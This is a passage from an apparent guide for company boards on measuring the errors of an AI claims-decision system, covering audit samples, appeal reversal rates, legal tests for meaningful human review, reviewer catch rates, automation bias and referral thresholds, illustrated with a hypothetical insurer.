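Decline rates can help the board choose which groups to sample. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* compared requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests for everyone else. Nursing home residents may have different needs, so the gap doesn't prove that their requests were wrongly denied more often. The Office asked CMS to find out the reasons. Auditing a sample from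 each group would show how much of the gap comes from errors.

The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes its model. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels (2021)* points out that models with similar overall performance can differ markedly in their predictions for individuals and may treat groups differently. A new claims model with the same 96.4% accuracy could be wrong about different people.

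An error rate applies only to the system and period the sample came from. In its 2026 letter, APRA criticised companies for relying on one-off and sample-based checks, which it considered ill suited to models that learn, adapt and degrade over time. It wants continuous monitoring. This is a fair objection to an annual audit, but monitoring can't replace the sample. If the share of claims that the system recommends declining jumps from 20% to 25% overnight, monitoring will show the change the next morning, but somebody still has to read the files to find out whether the extra declines are right. The insurer can do both, and it can spread its 400 checks of declined claims over the quarter, at about 31 a week, to find faults sooner.

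Speed matters because a faulty system repeats its mistakes. In one case from the 2019 sample, an insurer's software chose the wrong tax number for a provider and so refused a $108 physical therapy claim. The insurer told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests. When a sampled file is wrong, the company should look for other decisions affected by the same fault.

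### What appeals and complaints can show

Customer appeals already give companies one source of information about wrong decisions. Appeals are easy to count, and they come from people with a strong reason to find the mistake. But the customers who appeal are not a random sample.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives figures for the whole programme. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The reversal rate doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong, because most were never appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 885 went unchallenged and 115 were appealed, of which 93 were reversed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly,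 the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to 98%, if none were.

Only a sample that includes unchallenged denials can narrow that range. The 13.3% from the 2019 audit suggests the true figure is nearer the bottom, though insurers may have changed their practices since. A board that relied on reversals would have missed most of the wrong denials in that audit. The HHS Office of Inspector General projected that 1,631 of the authorization requests denied that week met Medicare's rules, and that insurers had reversed only 343 of those denials, about a fifth, within three months. For refused payments, the share reversed was about a third.

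A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Insurers may also reverse a denial to protect their ratings or save money. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), losing there damages the plan's public star rating. When few patients appeal, approving their requests may cost less than defending the denials.

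Newer data fit that explanation without proving it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In the latter two markets, upheld denials do not automatically go to an outside reviewer, but these markets also differ from Medicare Advantage in many other ways. The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% does not show improvement. The rules behind the 2025 data also require insurers to publish percentages but not counts, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

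Reversal rates also vary widely by type of care. In the June 2024 data that KFF cites, insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities but only 36% for long-term care hospitals. Patients had appealed 18% of the nursing facility denials and 36% of the hospital denials, so the shares of all denials that insurers reversed were much closer, at 17% and 13%. Patients can be harmed even when their appeals succeed, because the initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

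The share of appealed decisions that are reversed can be a misleading measure of an AI system's error rate. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, concerns a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. People often cite the case for a disputed "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the complaint also says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

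UnitedHealth disputes the claims and says it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*. The HHS Office of Inspector General separately found that insurers reversed 97% of appealed naviHealth denials for skilled nursing admissions. This reversal rate is a strong reason to investigate, but it is not an error rate for the program.

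A low number of appeals is even weaker evidence that the decisions are right. Customers may not know that they can appeal, or may be too ill or busy to do so, and a company can reduce appeals by making the form longer. Complaints also reveal almost nothing about overpayments, since few customers tell their insurer about them.

The hypothetical insurer can still learn from its appeals if it records why it reversed each decision. A reversal on the same evidence means that the first decision was probably wrong, while a reversal based on a new document may mean only that the company should have asked for the document sooner. Because the 400 sampled declines include customers who never appealed, the insurer can also compare them with those who did. If it finds many errors among customers who didn't appeal, it needs to fix both its decisions and an appeals process that isn't reaching those customers.

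## When is human intervention meaningful, and how can it be measured?

The hypothetical insurer's AI system recommends declining 20,000 claims each quarter, and judging by the audit sample, about 2,000 of these are valid. The reviewers who check the recommendations could catch all of these mistakes or none.

Human intervention is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. Most of this definition comes from data protection law, where the reviewer's role in a decision can determine which rules apply to it.

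### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

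Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In draft guidelines in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", a position that the campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed. Having an employee click "confirm" each time would therefore not be enough. *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, explains that oversight has to be more than a token gesture and that the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds.

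In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, kept the details secret and pointed out that its customers make the lending decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

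The court did not say how often decisions must match a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Its ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another, so it did not decide when a company's reviewers rely too heavily on their own company's system. Still, an insurer whose reviewers confirm 95% of proposed refusals should expect someone to argue that they do.

Dutch courts have examined reviewers more directly. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases where drivers sought information about automated decisions from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in deactivating drivers it suspected of fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered both companies to explain automated decisions about drivers.

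The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over accounts that software deactivated between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority counts human review only if it is effective and can change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has appealed. It says the investigation concerned policies it abandoned years ago and that people now review such decisions, according to Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda*.

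Britain has loosened the rule but kept the test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, set out what it expects in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person should:

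- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants this for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect, with a record of what the person did. It does not accept occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The insurer's audit sample therefore measures its decisions without making any of the unsampled ones less automated. (The ICO uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, it reserves "human intervention" for a review that a customer can request afterwards.)

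Employers can choose between consistent, real human involvement in decisions and full automation with the legal safeguards, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. Many seem to have done neither. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it alone without effective oversight, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The UK rules are still developing, and a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

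Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Even if the maker meets this duty, a customer's reviewers may never use the override, so the act separately requires companies using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the main high-risk ones to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't mention claims on home or motor policies, so a system like the hypothetical insurer's may fall outside it.

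### What a reviewer needs

These rules differ in scope and force, but they agree on what a reviewer needs. For the insurer, the conditions look like this:

| Condition | What reviewers need | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to pay a claim that the system would decline | Overrides need a manager's signature, but confirmations don't |
| Competence | Knowledge of the policies and of the system's usual mistakes | New reviewers start without training in either |
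| Information | The whole file, including what the customer has added | The screen shows a risk score and a short summary |
| Time | Enough minutes to read the file | The daily quota allows two minutes per claim |
| Influence | A decision that comes before the refusal and can stop it | The refusal letter goes out before the reviewer has finished |

Reviewers can lose their authority in practice without anyone formally taking it away. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overturning it takes a written justification, a tired reviewer will confirm. The ICO warned that reviewers must feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

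The legal tests focus less on whether reviewers can stay alert and want to do the job well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on earlier work that treats both as requirements, alongside knowledge and the power to intervene. They ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and explored how people experience the work, so they can't show which approach catches more errors.

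The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection regulator for the EU institutions, also warns against relying on systems to hand unusual cases to humans. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025) includes the belief that they do so reliably, when most can't detect their own limits well enough. In a checklist published in May 2026, EDPS (2026) adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs it and carries it out, with more formal processes where the risk to people is high. A board can check most of the conditions in the table by reading job descriptions, training records and screen designs, but it needs figures to find out whether reviewers correct wrong decisions.

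### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate is the share of reviewed AI recommendations that the human reviewer changes. It is easy to calculate because the claims software logs every change. Directors may also find it reassuring, since a rate above zero seems to prove that reviewers aren't rubber-stamping.

The insurer could have either of two teams review its 20,000 proposed refusals. Each team would override 1,000 of them, an override rate of 5%. Team A would correct 600 wrong refusals but also pay 400 claims that the policy doesn't cover. Team B would correct 950 and wrongly pay 50. For comparison, the last column shows a reviewer who overrides 1,000 files at random without reading them. Since a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, about 100 of these overrides would correct a mistake and 900 would create one.

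| | Team A | Team B | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 600 | 950 | 100 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 400 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 1,800 | 1,100 | 2,800 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 47.5% | 5% |

Without review, 2,000 decisions would be wrong. Team A removes 200 errors, Team B removes 900 and the random reviewer adds 800, but a board that sees only the override rate can't tell them apart.

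Team A looks better if a wrong decline again counts five times as much as a wrong payment. It leaves 1,400 wrong declines and 400 wrong payments, or 7,400 units of harm instead of 10,000. That is 26% less harm, with only 10% fewer errors. Team B reduces harm to 5,300 units, while the random reviewer still increases it, to 10,400.

Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 3%, the system may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped reading the files. Setting a 5% target would make the rate even harder to interpret, because reviewers could always reach it by overturning a few more decisions, whether or not those decisions were wrong.

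The override rate becomes useful once the company knows roughly how many recommendations are wrong. Suppose the reviewers had overridden only 100 of the 20,000. Even if every override was right, they would have caught only 5% of the 2,000 mistakes. In its 2019 post, the ICO said that regular risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a reviewer who routinely agrees with a system that is almost always right may be doing the job well.

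### Catch rate and harmful overrides

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI recommendations that the human reviewer corrects. To estimate it, the insurer takes the 40 wrong recommendations that its audit found among 400 sampled declines and counts how many the reviewers corrected. If they had corrected 19, the catch rate would be 47.5%.

Forty files is a very small sample, however. The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 33% to 63%, and for a team that corrected 12 of the 40, or 30%, it runs from about 18% to 45%. The ranges overlap, so one quarter's audit can't reliably distinguish Team B from Team A. Four quarters' audits together would contain about 160 wrong recommendations, which would be enough if the system and the team had stayed much the same all year.

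The catch rate also covers only the recommendations that reviewers see. Team B catches 26% of all 3,600 wrong recommendations, which include wrong payments that nobody reviews. A team could reach a 100% catch rate by overturning every refusal, but it would then pay 18,000 invalid claims.

The board therefore needs to see the catch rate alongside harmful overrides, which are changes that turn a right recommendation into a wrong decision. Harmful overrides are easier to measure because the company knows which files the reviewers changed. If qualified handlers recheck 200 of the 1,000 overrides from each team, they should find about 80 harmful ones for Team A and 10 for Team B. The intervals are far apart, at roughly 33% to 47% of overrides for Team A and 3% to 9% for Team B.

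A reviewer may know something that the file doesn't show. Suppose she phones a customer, learns that the burst pipe was in the flat upstairs and pays the claim without writing this down. The handler who rechecks the file will count her override as harmful. The insurer should ask reviewers to record their reasons and let them respond before it counts an override against them. It should also be careful about rewarding low numbers of harmful overrides, since reviewers can most reliably avoid them by never overriding the AI.

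### Planted test cases

A company can also test its reviewers by slipping files with known answers into their normal work. Airport security routinely does this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The insurer could prepare 200 valid claims a quarter, attach a wrong recommendation to decline each one, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 95, or 47.5%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, much less than with 40 files from the audit. The insurer would also need to include some correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would get a perfect score.

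Experiments on automation bias, which is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, use much the same design. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

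Training reviewers to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. They randomly assigned the doctors to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in some cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the group given sound advice and about 73% in the other group. The doctors worked on written cases, without patients present or colleagues to consult, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital. They do suggest that a board shouldn't accept a training certificate as proof that reviewers will catch mistakes.

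Planted cases have weaknesses too. Staff may recognise them, especially if the mistakes are too obvious or the same customer names recur. The tests can also change how staff behave. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the insurer's system were wrong in only 20 of 20,000 refusals, planting 200 more wrong ones would make mistakes eleven times as common. Reviewers might then become more watchful than usual, and the test would overstate their real catch rate. With 2,000 genuine mistakes already in the queue, the effect should be small.

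### Review time and the Cigna case

Short review times can show that a review didn't happen. For example, the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a procedure called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. Software flagged claims for treatments that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. According to the company's internal records, its doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

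Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that checked codes for common, low-cost procedures against published coverage policies and did not use AI. It also said the check took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. A patient could still have to pay the bill.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no medical judgment in a typical case. But the figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If the rule was sound and the codes were accurate, most of the refusals could have been correct even without a doctor's review.

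To judge workload, the board can start by calculating how much time reviewers have for each claim. Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on files have 3,900 hours in a quarter, or just under 12 minutes for each of 20,000 claims. If the system begins to decline 25,000 claims and the company hires nobody, that falls to a little over nine minutes. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for an accountancy magazine, suggest that boards ask how many decisions AI makes each day, how many get human review and what happens when there are too many to review. If nobody has planned for that, reviewers will probably just spend less time on each claim.

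An average review time of 12 minutes can hide very short reviews, since reviewers who spend 23 minutes on half of the files and one minute on the rest have the same average. The insurer could report the share of refusals confirmed in under two minutes, though some of these will be duplicate claims that take seconds to recognise. A long review time proves little, since a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch, and reviewers who know that the company times them may leave files open on purpose.

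### Results by reviewer, and a first judgment without the AI

Team averages can hide differences between reviewers. Team B's 5% could come from ten people who each override about 5%, or from two who override 20% and eight who override just over 1%. In the second case, whether a customer gets a careful review depends on which reviewer gets the claim. If the company assigns files at random and each person reviews 2,000, a gap that wide can't be due to chance. If senior staff get the difficult claims, though, their override rates should be higher.

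Catch rates for individual reviewers are much less reliable. The audit's 40 wrong recommendations come to about four for each of the ten reviewers. Even with 20 planted cases per person, the margin of error is around 22 percentage points. The insurer can use such results to decide whom to train or whose files to check next, but it would be unfair to base pay on them. The board needs to know how much catch rates vary between reviewers and whether managers are addressing the variation, but it rarely needs to see names.

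The insurer can also ask reviewers to decide a case before they see the AI's answer. The software records this first judgment, shows the AI's recommendation and then records the final decision. The insurer can then see how often the recommendation led reviewers to abandon a correct answer and how often it led them to correct a mistake. Neither the override rate nor the catch rate shows this.

Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's advice can change their behaviour as well as measure it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including having them decide first. These reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer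 before seeing the AI's reading of an X-ray were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. People can get attached to their first answer, so a company that introduces this step has to track overrides that make decisions worse as well as those that correct errors.

The hypothetical insurer's reviewers receive only claims that the system recommends declining, so they know the recommendation before they open the file. To get an independent judgment, the insurer would have to mix in claims that the system recommended paying. This would take more staff time, but reviewers would also check some of the 80,000 payments, which no one reviews now. If a full first judgment takes too long for every claim, the insurer could require one for a few hundred randomly chosen claims each quarter.

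### Does review improve decisions or excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that governments have relied on human review far too readily, because people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the requirement gives false reassurance, since agencies can adopt a flawed algorithm on the assumption that a human will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame. He would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

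Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are more hopeful about oversight but share part of the worry. They warn that a poor arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Team A's directors could easily come under this illusion. Told that one decline recommendation in ten is wrong, they might accept that error rate because a person checks each recommendation, even though the company would still turn down 1,400 valid claims a quarter after the checks.

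A county child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania provides good evidence on the other side. Call workers there used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and other records about the family, and many evidently used them.

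The study examined real work with real stakes, which makes it more convincing than a laboratory task. However, the researchers judged each displayed score against the score the software should have shown, and that correct score could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. The study shows that people can notice when a system malfunctions, but it provides much less evidence about whether they notice mistakes the system makes while working as designed, which are the kind the insurer's reviewers mostly face.

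Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better.

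The insurer therefore can't assume that review is worth having. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used volunteers on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a claims handler may have 15 years' experience and can phone the customer. Both Team A and Team B improve on the system alone. As AI systems get better, the insurer's reviewers may introduce more errors than they correct, and the insurer will notice only if it measures both.

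The evidence supports Green's demand for proof more than it supports giving up on review. People catch errors when they have information that the system lacks, as the hotline workers did, but they do badly when they see only the same image or summary as the system, next to its confident suggestion. Until the insurer has measured its reviewers' catch rate, its directors shouldn't use human review to justify accepting a high error rate in the system.

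Better design may also mean reviewing fewer files. Suppose the insurer could identify 5,000 proposed refusals that contain 1,400 of the 2,000 mistakes. The same ten reviewers would have 47 minutes for each file instead of 12. If the extra time let them catch 80% of the mistakes in those files, they would correct 1,120, more than Team B does by reviewing all 20,000. But the other 15,000 refusals, about 600 of them wrong, would go out without anyone reading them. Under the ICO's draft guidance these would be solely automated decisions, and the company would have to inform the customers and let them make representations, contest the refusal and have a person review it. Many of these customers never really got a human review under the old system, but now they would all have to request one, and as the Medicare figures showed, most people who receive a refusal never challenge it.

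## What does an exception rate show?

If the hypothetical insurer has people check only the claims most likely to be wrong, its directors will want to know how many claims are checked. One figure they could use is the exception rate, the share of cases that leave the standard procedure. A low rate can mean either that the system handles nearly every claim well or that difficult claims go through without anyone looking at them.

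### Four kinds of exception

Suppose the insurer adds a third route for claims. When its AI system is unsure about a claim, the system refers it to a specialist instead of paying it or recommending a refusal. Managers can also waive a rule for a single claim, for example when a customer missed the deadline because she was in hospital. A report might call both of these exceptions, and use the same word for a safety check that somebody skipped or an AI system that is running without approval. For one quarter, the insurer's figures might look like this:

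| Kind | What the company counts | What it divides by | Question it answers | Insurer's quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waived rule | Claims for which a manager set a rule aside | All claims | How often do the rules not fit the case? | 600 of 100,000 (0.6%) |
| Referral | Claims the system passed to a specialist because it was unsure | All claims | How much work can the system do alone? | 2,400 of 100,000 (2.4%) |
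| Skipped control | Large payments that went out without the required second signature | All payments that needed one | Do staff follow the safeguards? | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |
| Unapproved system | AI systems running without the required approval | All AI systems in use | Does the company control what it runs? | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The insurer can add waivers and referrals together because both are counted in claims. If no claim had both, 3,000 claims left the standard procedure, an exception rate of 3%. This rate still mixes managers' decisions to waive a rule with referrals that the company designed into the process.

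Adding the other two gives a total of 3,061 "exceptions", which has no sensible denominator because it mixes claims, missing signatures and a piece of software. The unapproved system counts as one exception even if it makes 10,000 decisions a quarter. If referrals fell by 200 while missing signatures doubled to 120 and unapproved systems rose from one to five, the total would drop to 2,925, and a board that saw only the total would think control had improved.

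A company can also count only the unapproved systems it has found. If the insurer built its inventory from approval forms, it would report none. EC-Council's *Board-Level Metrics for Measuring AI Accountability* (2026) advises boards to worry more about silent exceptions than visible ones, and to ask how many exceptions bypass risk review or extend a pilot indefinitely. EC-Council sells training in AI governance and offers no data for this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

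### Why the rate can fall when nothing has improved

The insurer's 3,000 exceptions are unevenly spread. Of its 100,000 claims, 90,000 are simple, such as a cracked phone, and 1% of these (900) leave the standard procedure. The other 10,000 are complex, such as a house fire, and 21% of these (2,100) do. The overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by how many claims are in each group:

(90% × 1%) + (10% × 21%) = 3%

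The next quarter has fewer storms, and the insurer receives 95,000 simple claims and 5,000 complex ones. Each group's exception rate stays the same, so 950 simple and 1,050 complex claims leave the standard procedure. The total is 2,000, and the overall exception rate falls to 2%. Managers could tell the board that exceptions are down by a third, although the company treats each type of claim as it did before.

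The overall rate can fall even when the rate rises in both groups. If the rates had risen to 1.1% for simple claims and 23% for complex ones, there would have been 2,195 exceptions, or 2.2%, still below the earlier 3%. The insurer can remove the effect of the mix by applying the new rates to the old numbers of claims. This gives 3% again in the first example, so the change in mix explains the whole fall, and about 3.3% in the second.

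Hospitals have the same problem with warnings on their computer systems. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that the share of times staff override one such warning depends on how many patients there are and how ill they are.

The company also has to check that nobody has changed the labels. If staff had reclassified 5,000 ordinary complex claims as simple, the total would still be 3,000, but the rate for "simple" claims would have roughly doubled, to 2.1%.

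A fall from 3% to 2% is far too large to be chance when there are 100,000 claims. If the mix hasn't changed, the board should consider other causes:

- The model has improved, so it is now rightly confident about claims it used to refer. In that case, errors among the claims it handles alone should not rise.
- The model has become overconfident. An update has raised its confidence scores without making it more accurate.
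- Somebody has loosened the referral threshold, which is the level of confidence below which the system refers a claim. The log of changes to the software's settings should show this.
- Staff have stopped recording exceptions. Managers may still be waiving rules, but no longer filling in the form.
- The specialists' queue is full. If they can take only 2,000 claims a quarter and the software sends the rest down the standard route, referrals will never exceed 2,000, however many claims need a specialist.

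The insurer's audit sample can reveal missing records. Suppose the handlers find that 6 of the 400 sampled payments broke a rule and have no waiver on file. If that 1.5% rate held across all 80,000 payments, there would be about 1,200 such cases, twice the number of waivers that managers recorded. With only 6 cases in the sample, the true number could be from about 550 to 2,600, but adding even 550 to the recorded waivers would nearly double the total.

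### What a referral threshold does

Researchers have studied systems that decline to answer when they are unsure since at least 1970. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper about a fast decision model, defines the two usual measures. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, because its confidence is at or above the threshold. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

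selective risk = wrong answers at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and the referral rate is the remainder. A board that sees only the referral rate has half of the information, because it can't see how often the system is wrong on the cases it decides. Raising the threshold usually sends more cases to people and should leave fewer errors among the rest.

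Without referrals, the insurer's system would be wrong about 3,600 of 100,000 claims. Suppose each referred claim takes a specialist half an hour, each specialist has 390 hours a quarter for files, and specialists get 5% of these difficult claims wrong. The insurer could then choose between thresholds like these (the errors are those that exist before reviewers check the proposed refusals):

| Claims referred | Specialists needed | Errors among claims not referred | Specialists' errors | Total errors |
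|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,600 (3.6%) | 0 | 3,600 |
| 2,400 | about 3 | 2,880 (3.0%) | 120 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 13 | 2,000 (2.2%) | 500 | 2,500 |
| 30,000 | about 38 | 950 (1.4%) | 1,500 | 2,450 |

The first 2,400 referrals take three specialists and prevent 600 errors. Going from 10,000 referrals to 30,000 takes 25 more specialists and prevents only 50 more errors, because the system was already right about most of the extra claims and the specialists get some of them wrong. At some point another referral is no longer worth its cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives this break-even threshold from the cost of a review and the human expert's error rate. The insurer can calculate its own threshold only if it has measured how often its specialists are wrong.

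How much human review an AI system needs also depends on whether it is less confident in the answers it gets wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and the researchers looked for the rule that would send the fewest answers to a clinician while making 76% of the final results correct. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. A board comparing only their accuracy would see almost no difference, although GPT-5.4 would need about a third more review.

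These figures come from a single kind of medical task with a modest target, so an insurer can't use them to decide how many claims to refer. The method is more useful, because Chatrath and colleagues chose each rule on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on cases they had held back. If a company picks the best-looking threshold and reports its results on the same files, the threshold will probably look better than it is.

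A threshold also works reliably only if the confidence scores keep matching the same levels of accuracy. Researchers call a system calibrated if, for example, it gets 90% of claims right when its confidence is 90%. If an update from the insurer's vendor gives 90% confidence to claims the system gets right only 80% of the time, referrals will fall and errors will rise, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

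The scores can also shift because the claims have changed. Some companies might use two thresholds, paying claims that score above the upper one, declining those below the lower one and referring those in between to specialists. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses how the best thresholds depend on the spread of scores and the performance target. If a new type of policy produces many middling scores, the old thresholds may send specialists more claims than they can handle.

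Some systems also have a built-in "I don't know" answer. *GLiDE* distinguishes this from a referral threshold because the model learns that answer in training, while the company using the model can set the threshold at any level afterwards. When referrals fall, directors should therefore ask whether the company changed its threshold or received a new model.

### How banks track exceptions to their lending rules

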